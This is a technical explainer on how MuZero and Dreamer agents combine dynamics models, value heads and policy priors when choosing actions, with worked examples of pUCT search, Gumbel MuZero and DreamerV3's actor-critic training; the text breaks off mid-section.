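# Opaque value functions and policy priors in MuZero and Dreamer agents

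## The parts of a MuZero or Dreamer agent and which of them are opaque

MuZero and Dreamer are two families of reinforcement learning agents, which try actions in a game or simulated world, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their neural networks to collect more. DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that it matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings and learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. The journal version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, appeared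 in 2025. Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), still learns its behaviour inside a learned model of the world.

MuZero and Dreamer agents each learn a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Neither agent picks actions with this model alone. Each also has a value head, which estimates future reward, and a policy network, which assigns probabilities to actions. Both of these output numbers without reasons. The dynamics model seems like a natural place to start explaining what the agent does, because people can check predictions about the world against what happens.

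### The vocabulary, with a robot at a junction

A hypothetical robot stands at a junction. If it steps left, it picks up a coin worth 1 point and the episode ends. If it goes right, it reaches a prize worth 5 points in three steps, and the first two steps earn nothing.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the square the robot stands on. An action is a move the robot can make in that state, and the reward is the number it receives after a single step. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, once for every further step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left returns 1 and going right returns $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, going right returns only $0.16 \times 5 = 0.8$, so going left for the coin gives the higher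 return.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the return to expect from it if the agent goes on following a particular policy, or in the notation of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, \pi,\ s_0 = s\Big]$$

A state's value depends on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the state. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the junction has a value of 4.05 for a robot that always turns right, but about 2.53 for one that tosses a coin there. The value combines the rewards, the discount factor and the agent's own later behaviour into one number, and they can't be recovered from that number alone.

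Real agents look much further ahead than this robot. Dreamer uses $\gamma = 0.997$, as does MuZero on Atari games, so a reward loses half its weight only after about 231 steps. In board games MuZero doesn't discount, and only the final result counts.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero consists of three learned functions. The representation function $h$ takes recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and the actions that went with them) and turns them into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action and produces the next hidden state along with the immediate reward, so MuZero's reward predictor sits inside its dynamics function. The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value:

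$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

Here $k$ counts imagined steps. He and colleagues call the output $p$ the policy prior because it is only a starting point. Before each move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences guided by the prior, the predicted rewards and the value head. MuZero then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

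For training, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a stretch of recorded play, encoded its first moment with $h$, and ran the model forward for five steps using the actions that the agent had really taken. At each step they compared three outputs with three targets, and training pushed down the sum of the mismatches, each written $D$ here:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, D_{\text{policy}}(p^k, \pi^k) + D_{\text{value}}(v^k, z^k) + D_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

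The reward target $u$ is the reward the environment gave. The policy target $\pi$ is the distribution of visits from the search at that moment. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the real rewards over the next $n$ steps plus the search's value estimate for everything after that. Using an estimate in place of the later rewards is called bootstrapping. The last term keeps the weights small.

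In this formula, the policy targets, and in Atari part of the value targets, come from the agent's own earlier search, which relied on earlier versions of the same outputs. A policy prior, unlike a predicted reward, therefore can't be checked against a log of the game alone. The formula also has no term that compares the hidden state with the true state of the game.

### Dreamer in the same terms

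Dreamer's world model is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory forward from step to step. Hafner and colleagues write the memory as $h_t$ (no relation to MuZero's function $h$) and the code for the current image as $z_t$, and the two together form the state. A sequence model updates the memory from the previous state and action, and a dynamics predictor guesses the next image code from the memory alone:

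$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

These two make up the dynamics model. While Dreamer is acting, an encoder computes $z_t$ from the real image. In a rollout without images, the prediction $\hat{z}_t$ replaces it. A reward predictor, a predictor of whether the episode continues, and a decoder that reconstructs the image all take the state as input. Training compares the outputs of all three with recorded experience. It also moves the dynamics predictor's output closer to the code that the encoder computes from the real next image.

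Dreamer's value head is called the critic, and its policy network is called the actor. The critic predicts a distribution of returns, and the mean of that distribution serves as the value. Both networks take the state directly as input and learn mainly from 16-step rollouts of the world model. Training fits the critic to returns that include its own estimates for later states, and shifts the actor towards actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate.

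Dreamer samples each action from the actor "without lookahead planning". *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses a model to select actions, from background planning, which uses a model to update a policy. MuZero does both. Dreamer does only background planning, so when it chooses an action, its dynamics model summarizes the present but does not forecast what will follow.

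| Part | In MuZero | In Dreamer | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | $g$, acting on hidden states | sequence model and dynamics predictor | MuZero: none of its own. Dreamer: the code of the next real image |
| Reward predictor | an output of $g$ | a separate output | the reward received |
| Value head | an output of $f$ | the critic | MuZero: game result or bootstrapped return. Dreamer: bootstrapped return, mostly from imagined rollouts |
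| Policy network | the policy prior, where search starts | the actor, which chooses directly | MuZero: the search's visit counts. Dreamer: no fixed target, a push towards higher return |

### Running, decoding and reading a dynamics model

People mean different things when they call a dynamics model transparent. The weakest meaning is that anyone can give the model a state and an action and see the output. Every MuZero and Dreamer model is transparent in this sense, but MuZero's model outputs a predicted reward and a block of unlabelled numbers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks ways of obtaining a world model by the safety they would offer, and puts a "trained black-box world simulator" one level above having no world model.

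A more demanding requirement is that a decoder can turn the states into pictures or objects. Dreamer has such a decoder from the start. Given five images of a maze or a walking robot and the actions that follow, it can generate the next 45 frames. The decoder is there to improve performance as much as to let people see the states, since Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's scores depend mostly on the training signal from reconstructing the input. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant without reconstruction, explains that this signal forces all the information in an observation through the hidden state.

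MuZero has no decoder, but researchers can add one. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder on 9x9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. The decoder barely reduced playing strength. The Go agent was rated 1089 Elo, against 1000 for the version without a decoder, while in Atari one score rose, one fell and one hardly changed. For positions like those from late in training, the decoded Go boards were accurate and stayed so for a few imagined steps, but they were blurred by the twentieth. Decoded Atari frames were less accurate, especially for small moving objects. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that a trajectory through MuZero's learned dynamics often departs from the hidden states that real observations would produce, so some of the blur probably comes from the model drifting and not just from a weak decoder.

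A decoded picture can leave out information that the value head and policy network use, because they take the hidden state as input, not the picture. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even with no imagined steps, yet the agent averaged about 359 points in a game that requires hitting the ball. The hidden state presumably carries the ball's position in a form that the decoder couldn't recover.

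Dynamics are transparent in the strongest sense when a person can read the transitions themselves as rules or code. AlphaZero's were, because its search ran on a simulator of the actual game rules. For less tidy domains, *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the transition function as a program over named variables such as counts, prices and flags. On three small test worlds, the accepted programs matched the true dynamics in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. Learned models have trouble matching whole rollouts because errors compound. A model that gets 95% of single steps exactly right gets a 20-step rollout exactly right only about 36% of the time.

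In this preprint, which comes largely from the company behind the software it tests, "verified" means only that the program ran, respected the declared constraints and passed some probes. With a weak language model, the checks accepted every program, although none was correct in all its branches. The method also needs a domain that somebody can describe in symbols, which rules out learning from raw pixels. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that future agents should learn models that are formally analysable as well as predictive, but it proposes a research programme and does not describe any standard MuZero or Dreamer agent.

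Only this last sense gives a transparent dynamics model in full, one whose states and transitions a person can read and check.

### Why MuZero's own model falls short

MuZero's standard model is opaque because of how it is trained, not just because of its size. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Inside the search tree, MuZero doesn't rule out illegal moves and can search past the end of the game. It learns to handle both fairly well, but nobody should expect to find the rules of chess by inspecting $g$.

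The goal for such a model is called value equivalence. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, relative to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if for every policy and function in those sets, and in every state, both models give the same expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The two models may differ in any other way, including in which state they predict will come next.

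Suppose the junction had a second corridor on the right, with the same length and prize but painted blue. A model that puts the robot in the blue corridor when it is in the grey one is wrong about where the robot is, but it still gets all of those sums right, as long as the value functions in question rate the two corridors alike. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the sets narrows the choice of models until only the true one remains, but MuZero trains on data from the policies it has followed. Jinke He and colleagues found that its learned model became less accurate the further a policy strayed from the one that had gathered the data.

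Even if a much better decoder, or replacing the learned model with hand-checked code, made every state and transition as readable as the rules of chess, the value head and the policy network would still be opaque. Knowing that a state means "robot at the junction" doesn't explain why a network with millions of weights assigns it a value of 4.05.

### What will happen, what the agent will do, and why

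Three questions are easy to confuse: what will happen if the agent takes a given action, what the agent will do, and why it prefers that action. Here, "prefers" means only that the agent gives the action a higher probability or score than the alternatives.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) built explanations for a DreamerV3 agent. Its world model could show users what would have followed from the action they had expected, but the researchers had to train a second model to show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to choose that action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, treats dynamics, evaluation and action as separate stages at which errors can enter, and warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

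A dynamics model can predict by itself what will happen if the agent does X, because the action is one of its inputs. It computes $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and anyone can supply $a$. Grimm and colleagues define a model as rewards and transitions, without the policy. Similarly, the world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts what would follow in the world from a given output of the AI, regardless of how the AI arrived at that output.

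Because of the same independence, the answer doesn't carry over to the other two questions. A complete map of the junction shows that left earns 1 and right earns 0, 0 and then 5. That map is correct for a robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ that turns right for the prize, for a robot with $\gamma = 0.4$ that turns left for the coin, and for a robot that turns right because its policy network learned to put all the probability there and it never tries the left. Watching the robots would separate the one that turns left from the other two, but it would not show why those two turn right.

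This independence is limited for predictions beyond the next step. To predict where the robot will be ten steps from now if it starts with X, the dynamics model needs nine more actions. A person can supply them, but if they are supposed to be the agent's own actions, they have to come from Dreamer's actor or from MuZero's search, which uses the policy prior and value head.

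## Tracing a MuZero decision to the prior, the value head and the model

MuZero's search is arithmetic on stored numbers, so anyone who can run the program can log every number behind a move and record which network produced it. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the whole procedure, which runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

### One simulation, step by step

The search tree starts as a single node, the root, which holds the hidden state for the current moment. Every action at a node is an edge leading out of it. For each edge the program keeps a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and a prior probability $P$. After the first visit it also keeps the predicted reward and the next hidden state.

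A simulation begins with selection. The program moves down the tree from the root, and at each node it takes the edge with the highest score under a rule called pUCT:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, \bar{Q}(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \left( c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2} \right) \right]$$

The first term is how well the action has done so far. The second is a bonus proportional to the prior. It grows slowly with the total number of visits to the node and shrinks each time the search takes that action. The search therefore tries an action with a high prior early, then visits it less if its value turns out to be low. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. The logarithm adds little at normal search budgets, raising the large bracket from 1.25 at the start to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

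The bar over $Q$ means MuZero has rescaled the value to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. A gap of 0.3 between two actions is 30% of the range between those two values, which might be a fraction of a point in one situation and thousands of points in another. An edge that no simulation has taken starts with a value of 0.

When selection reaches an untried edge, MuZero expands it. The dynamics function $g$ computes the new hidden state and the reward for reaching it, and the prediction function $f$ computes a prior and a value for that state. Each simulation calls each function at most once. MuZero doesn't simulate past the leaf, because it uses the value head's output $v^l$ as an estimate of the return from the leaf onward.

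Backup then carries the result to every edge on the path. For a node at depth $k$ above a leaf at depth $l$, the program computes

$$G^k = \big(r_{k+1} + \gamma\, r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-k-1}\, r_l\big) + \gamma^{\,l-k}\, v^l$$

which is the predicted rewards between the node and the leaf, discounted, plus the discounted value of the leaf. It folds $G$ into the running average $Q$ of each edge and adds 1 to the edge's count. After the last simulation, only the counts at the root matter. In Atari training, MuZero samples an action in proportion to $N^{1/T}$, and lowers $T$ from 1 to 0.25 over the course of training so that the most visited action wins more and more often.

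| Step | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | $P(s,a)$ | policy prior |
| | $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ | earlier backups, or 0 by default |
| | 1.25 and 19652 | the programmers |
| Expansion | next hidden state | dynamics model |
| | $r^l$ | reward predictor |
| | $P$ for the new edges | policy prior |
| Leaf evaluation | $v^l$ | value head |
| Backup | $G^k$ | reward predictor and value head |
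| Choice | visit counts at the root | all of the above, over many simulations |

The dynamics model itself contributes the hidden states that the heads evaluate. An action's score consists of the outputs of the heads and the reward predictor for those states, and no number in the selection rule or the backup measures anything about the transition itself.

### How much of a backed-up value is the value head's

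The robot at the junction shows how the same value can come from different parts. Suppose that all its networks are accurate and $\gamma = 0.9$. A simulation that goes one step to the right collects a predicted reward of 0 and stops at a square where the value head outputs 4.5. The backup is $0.9 \times 4.5 = 4.05$, all of it from the value head. A later simulation that goes three steps to the right reaches the prize, and its backup is $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$, all of it from the reward predictor. The average stays at 4.05 while its source shifts from the value head to the reward predictor. An explanation of the right turn would have to mention the value head for the first simulation but could omit it for the later one.

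In Atari games, MuZero's search tree rarely extends far enough to include the reward the agent is working toward. At MuZero's discount of 0.997, the value estimate at a leaf five steps down keeps 98.5% of its weight. In a game that paid 1 point per step forever, the discounted return would be about 333 points, with about 5 coming from predicted rewards along a five-step line and 328 from the discounted value-head output. The value head's share of the total doesn't show how often it determines the move, because two actions may have nearly the same long-run value and differ only in whether the agent picks up a bonus now. In that case, the predicted reward decides between them. The decomposition therefore has to compare how each component differs between actions.

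This doubt doesn't arise in board games. They have no rewards along the way and no discounting, so the bracket in the backup formula disappears and $G$ is just $v^l$. Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward loss out of training for these games. If 100 simulations pass through a chess move, the value of that move is the average of 100 value-head outputs, each from the point of view of the player who is choosing.

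When AlphaZero's search reached checkmate, it used the true result from the simulator instead of a value estimate. MuZero uses its value head for finished positions too, having learned during training to keep predicting the same result past the end of the game. So even a forced mate in its search tree is scored by the network. If the dynamics model were perfectly readable, a person could confirm that every position MuZero considered before a chess move was legal and reachable, but the move would still depend on the values the network gave those positions.

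### What the prior leaves out

Atari has 18 actions, so there are $18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$ different sequences of five actions. Each simulation adds one node, which means 50 simulations can reach at most 50 new states. That is about one for every 38,000 five-action sequences, and too few to cover even the 324 sequences of two actions. Before any values have come back, the search can only use the prior to choose between actions. Values partly replace the prior in guiding that choice as the search goes on, since an action that scores badly on its first visit gets few more visits.

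The prior also keeps the imagined game within the rules. MuZero blocks illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search avoids them because the network has learned to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training games.

A small example shows how strongly a low prior can hold back a good action. A position has three actions with these priors and normalised values:

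| Action | Prior | Value once visited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.8 |

For simplicity, this example keeps the values fixed and leaves out exploration noise. During training on board games, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. On the first simulation, the total visit count is 0, so every score is 0 and the tie goes to A.

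After that, A's score is 0.5 plus its bonus, while B and C have only their bonuses. B's bonus exceeds A's score after 37 simulations. From then on, A and B share the visits at roughly ten to one, the ratio of their priors. After 50 simulations, the Atari budget, A has 46 visits, B has 4 and C has none. C's score is then about 0.09, against 0.67 for A. After 800 simulations, the board-game budget, the counts are 728, 72 and 0, and C's score has risen to 0.36, still well below the roughly 0.55 of A and B.

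C gets its first visit after about 1,600 simulations (1,608 when the rule is run step by step). That visit reveals its value of 0.8, and every simulation then goes to C for a long time. But the choice of action depends on visit counts, so C would need almost 1,500 more visits to pass A. The search would have to run for about 3,070 simulations before it chose C, the best action.

The prior of 0.01 is half of the cause. The other half is the default value of 0 for untried actions, which neither head produced. If untried actions started at 0.5, like A and B, C would get its first visit after about 100 simulations and become the most visited action long before 800. An account of the decision that lists only the learned parts would leave out this default.

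Training can then make the omission permanent. The policy network learns to match the visit counts, and C has none, so training pushes C's prior below 0.01 and the next search of the same position is even less likely to try it. A choice traced to the prior in a log is therefore partly the result of earlier searches and the values they used, most of which nobody saved.

### A formula for the prior's weight

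The pUCT rule splits every single selection into a value and a bonus, but the final choice depends on hundreds of selections, each of which changes the next. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a compact description of what the visits add up to. They proved that the shares of visits approximately track the probability distribution $\bar\pi$ that solves

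$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y} \Big[ \sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta, y] \Big], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}| + N}$$

Here $q$ holds the search values of the actions, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior, $N$ is the number of simulations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The first term is larger when the distribution favours high-valued actions. The second is a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. The prior's weight, $\lambda_N$, falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves it.

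The solution has a simple form:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, \pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action's share is proportional to its prior, and it rises steeply as its value approaches $\alpha$.

For the three actions above, with $c = 1.25$, the prior's weight is 0.167 at 50 simulations and 0.044 at 800. Putting in the values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 gives this comparison:

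| Simulations | Share of C in the ideal solution | Share of C in the visits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.85 | 0 |

So on an Atari simulation budget, the ideal solution would choose the best action almost half the time despite its 1% prior, while the real search never tries it. This seems to contradict the theorem by Grill and colleagues, which bounds the gap between the two distributions by $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)$, or only 0.04 for three actions and 50 simulations.

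The bound assumes that $\bar\pi$ stays constant during the search, but here it would change, because C's value would jump from 0 to 0.8 at the first visit. With the default 0 in place of 0.8, the ideal solution at 50 simulations becomes 0.907, 0.091 and 0.0025, close to the actual visit shares of 0.92, 0.08 and 0. The formula therefore summarizes well how the search combined its inputs, but it can't show that one of them was a placeholder. Grill and colleagues identify this problem, noting that because pUCT picks actions deterministically, it may need a very large number of simulations to try some of them even once, and that the training target improves only for actions that have been tried.

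They also built a version of MuZero that uses $\bar\pi$ to search, to act and to train the policy network. In the video game Ms. Pacman, it scored much higher than ordinary MuZero at 5 simulations per move, and the two reached comparable scores from about 24 simulations. The experiments used a scaled-down MuZero, though with settings tuned for the ordinary version. In an agent like this, the formula for the prior's weight is exact, since the agent samples its moves from $\bar\pi$. Even so, it would be slow to find C, because sampling from $\bar\pi$ would pick C about once in 400 simulations while its value is still 0.

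### Gumbel MuZero and an exact split

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) starts from an example in which search makes an agent do worse. Three actions have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values 0, 0 and 1. An agent that sampled from the prior without searching would earn 0.2 on average. An agent that used two simulations to evaluate the two most probable actions, and then played the better one, would earn 0.

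Gumbel MuZero works with logits, the logarithms of the prior probabilities up to an additive constant. At the root, it draws a random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution for each action and adds it to the action's logit. Taking the action with the highest sum is equivalent to sampling from the prior, and taking the top $m$ is equivalent to sampling $m$ actions without replacement. In Go, $m$ is at most 16.

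A procedure called sequential halving then shares out the simulations. It gives the candidates equal visits, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates there are four rounds, and in the first round each candidate gets 3 visits. The ranking in every round uses the sum

$$g(a) + \text{logits}(a) + \sigma(q(a)), \qquad \sigma(q) = \big(c_{\text{visit}} + \max_b N(b)\big)\, c_{\text{scale}}\; q$$

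and the agent plays the action that survives. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero, MuZero and their Gumbel versions, sets this against the older practice of sampling the move from visit counts. In the Gumbel version, the counts no longer choose the move. They only set the scale of the values through $\max_b N(b)$, so that values count for more as the search gets longer.

For training the policy network, Danihelka and colleagues use an improved policy $\pi'$ without the noise:

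$$\pi' = \text{softmax}\big(\text{logits} + \sigma(\text{completed } q)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the sums into probabilities. "Completed" means that an unvisited action gets an estimate of the position's average value instead of the default 0, so it is neither penalized nor favored for being unvisited. On average, $\pi'$ is provably at least as good as the prior, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among tree-search variants, many of which are mainly heuristics. The guarantee requires correct action values. In a board game these are value-head outputs, so the guarantee no longer applies if the value head is wrong.

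For someone trying to explain a decision, the attraction is that the formula adds its ingredients. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is exactly

$$\log\frac{\pi'(C)}{\pi'(A)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(A)}}_{\text{prior term}} + \underbrace{\sigma(q(C)) - \sigma(q(A))}_{\text{value term}}$$

*Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) shows that the improvement also holds when the logits and $\sigma$ are divided by the same temperature, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

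In the three-action example, suppose the search has tried all three actions and visited the most visited one 20 times. The prior term is $\log(0.01/0.90) = -4.5$. Danihelka and colleagues set $c_{\text{visit}} = 50$ everywhere, but $c_{\text{scale}} = 1$ in Go and chess and 0.1 in Atari.

| Setting | Prior term | Value term | Sum | C's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari scale | −4.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 | 0.08 |
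| Go and chess scale | −4.5 | +21 | +16.5 | over 0.999 |

With identical network outputs, the agent prefers A under one setting and C under the other. At the Atari scale, the value term can't outweigh the prior until some action has 100 visits, which is impossible with a budget of 50. The split shows which term determined the choice and that the choice depended heavily on a hand-picked constant.

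Raising that constant reduces the prior's influence but can also hurt performance. Danihelka and colleagues tried settings from 0.01 to 100 on Beam Rider, an Atari game in which the screen doesn't show everything that matters, and large settings gave worse scores. The prior seems to hold information there that the search values lack. In Go, where everything is on the board, performance was not very sensitive to the constant.

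### Splitting the value term further

The value term can be broken down further, because $\sigma$ only multiplies $q$ by a number, and $q$ is an average of predicted rewards and leaf values. Suppose the robot at the junction uses Gumbel MuZero with the Atari scale and equal priors for left and right, and tries each turn once, one step deep. Left has a value of 1, all from predicted reward, and right has a value of 4.05, all from the value head. After normalisation these become 0 and 1, and the value term favours right by 5.1.

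The predicted rewards contribute −1.67 of that 5.1, because the coin is on the left, and the value head contributes +6.77. The prior contributes nothing. The robot turns right because of one value-head output, 4.5 for the first square of the right-hand corridor. Someone with a map of the junction can confirm that this square lies to the right, and can also check the 4.5, because the corridor is short enough to follow to the prize. In chess or Ms. Pacman, nobody can follow all the lines from a leaf to the end, so the trace ends at a value that can't be checked this way.

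The split between the two terms is exact as arithmetic, but it only approximates what would happen with a different prior. Gumbel MuZero's standard version changes only the root and keeps MuZero's original selection rule below it, so the prior still influences which replies and continuations the search follows. A move's value is an average over those continuations. If the prior gives too little probability to the opponent's best reply, the move looks better than it is, and the error appears in the value term even though the value head may have been right about every position it evaluated. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes a similar effect at the root, where the way a search divides its budget changes which actions it evaluates and so changes the values. The reliable way to find out what a different prior would do is to change the prior and run the search again.

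The random numbers are a smaller complication. In training, a high $g(a)$ may lead the agent to choose a move that scores poorly on both other terms, so a log has to record the noise as a third entry. Danihelka and colleagues set the noise to zero in evaluation games of Go.

### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent variants mostly keep a learned policy and value estimate but change how they combine them. Some still start from pUCT, such as *TransZero* (2025), which expands MuZero's tree in parallel. *TransZero* describes the standard agent as selecting by pUCT and acting on root visit counts. It says ordinary search has to run one simulation at a time because each visit changes the counts, and therefore the scores for the next simulation. An analyst therefore can't delete one simulation from a finished log and assume the others would have stayed the same.

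*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) questions pUCT's bonus, which grows with the square root of the visit total. The older rule UCB1, which has a theoretical derivation, uses the square root of the total's logarithm. The paper derives rules that keep the prior and account for the variance of an action's values as well as their mean. The choice of bonus has large effects on unlikely actions. Grill and colleagues analyse a rule that combines a prior with the slower-growing logarithmic bonus, $q + c\sqrt{\pi_\theta(a) \log N/(1+n_a)}$, where $n_a$ is the action's visit count. With $c = 1.25$ and a default value of 0, action C from the example would go unvisited for nearly 10 million simulations. Anyone using that rule would presumably choose a different constant or default, but a trace can't be interpreted without knowing which rule produced it.

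Other variants build on the Gumbel approach. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) runs a Gumbel search on chess and 9x9 Go in which the policy used inside the tree is the prior improved by the current search values, and each expansion sends back the reward plus the discounted value of the new leaf. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* surveys designs that sample actions from such an improved policy where MuZero would apply pUCT. For these agents, the split into a prior term and a value term also applies inside the tree, which removes some of the mixing described above but requires computing the split at every node.

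The prior has even more influence in robots and other systems with continuous actions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of candidate actions from a proposal distribution, typically a bell curve produced by the policy network, and searches only among those. Under pUCT, an action with a prior of 0.01 goes untried for a long time, but its bonus keeps growing. An action outside the sampled set has no edge in the tree, so no number of simulations on that move would reach it, and the log contains no value for judging whether leaving it out was a mistake.

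## Tracing a Dreamer decision to the actor and the critic

Dreamer leaves much less to log than MuZero does. The record of one decision consists of a state, a list of action probabilities and the action the agent sampled from them. Dreamer builds no search tree when it acts, so there are no visit counts and no scores for the actions it didn't take.

### What runs when DreamerV3 acts

At every step, the agent updates its state from the new image and samples an action from the actor's probabilities. The actor has only three layers, but its input includes the memory $h_t$, which is a list of 8,192 numbers in the default 200-million-parameter version of DreamerV3.

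The dynamics predictor, the reward predictor, the decoder and the critic play no part in the choice, so deleting them from an agent that has finished training would not change how it acts. The sequence model, which is the other half of the dynamics model, still runs, but it only supplies a memory of what has happened so far.

Suppose someone edits the trained reward predictor so that it outputs 0 for the prize at the junction. MuZero's search would use the new number as soon as a simulation reached the prize, and the robot might turn left. A Dreamer robot would keep turning right until further training changed its actor.

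Sampling makes a single action harder to explain. With discrete actions, Hafner and colleagues sample from a mixture of 99% the actor's output and 1% a uniform distribution, so about one action in a hundred comes from the uniform part, regardless of the state. In a full Minecraft episode of 36,000 steps, about 360 actions do not depend on any network's output.

Someone can still use the dynamics model afterward to simulate both turns at the junction, and the critic to score them. The scores give a reason for turning right, but the networks that produced them had no part in the choice. It is the actual reason only to the extent that training made the actor's choices match such comparisons.

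The reverse world model that Singh and colleagues added to DreamerV3 has a similar gap. It is trained on replayed experience in reverse order, and it takes a next state and an action and generates the state that should have come before. The method as they describe it doesn't run the actor on the generated state to check that the actor would choose that action. In a trial, 70 people had to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a small game world, and the generated pictures significantly improved the participants' understanding of the policy. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted the agent to fixed layouts, where the states that came before an action in the past are probably close to those in which the actor would choose it again.

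### How imagined rollouts train the critic

The actor's tendencies come from training. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) describes this training as two learning loops, one for the world model and one for the actor and critic. Each imagined rollout for the actor and critic starts from a recorded moment, and the actor chooses the actions. Every step has a predicted reward $r_t$ and a flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A rollout has 16 states including the first, so there are 15 rewards before the last state.

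Each state in the rollout then gets a target, the λ-return:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\Big), \qquad R^{\lambda}_{16} = v_{16}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's estimate. (Hafner and colleagues print it with the index $t$, but the formula already includes $r_t$, so the value should be that of the next state.) The computation starts at the last state, where the target is just the critic's estimate, and runs backwards. The target for the state before it is one predicted reward plus the discounted estimate. At every earlier step, the formula blends the critic's estimate for the next state with the return already computed from that state on.

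The parameter $\lambda$ sets how the return estimate blends the rollout's predicted rewards with the critic's values. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate would use the critic only at the end of the rollout, and at $\lambda = 0$ it would use the critic's value right after the first reward. DreamerV3 uses 0.95, so at each step the critic's value gets 5% of the weight and the return computed from later steps gets the rest.

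Training then fits the critic to these targets. The targets include the critic's own estimates, so an error could reinforce itself. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues hold the critic close to a moving average of its own past versions. They also train it on recorded sequences with the rewards that the environment actually gave, using a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the imagined rollouts.

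### How much of a return comes from the critic

Take again the game that pays 1 point per step forever, with a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 333 points. If $\lambda$ were 1, the 15 imagined rewards would supply this share of it:

$$1 - \gamma^{15} = 1 - 0.997^{15} \approx 4.4\%$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, each further reward is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda \approx 0.947$ instead of 0.997, and the share drops:

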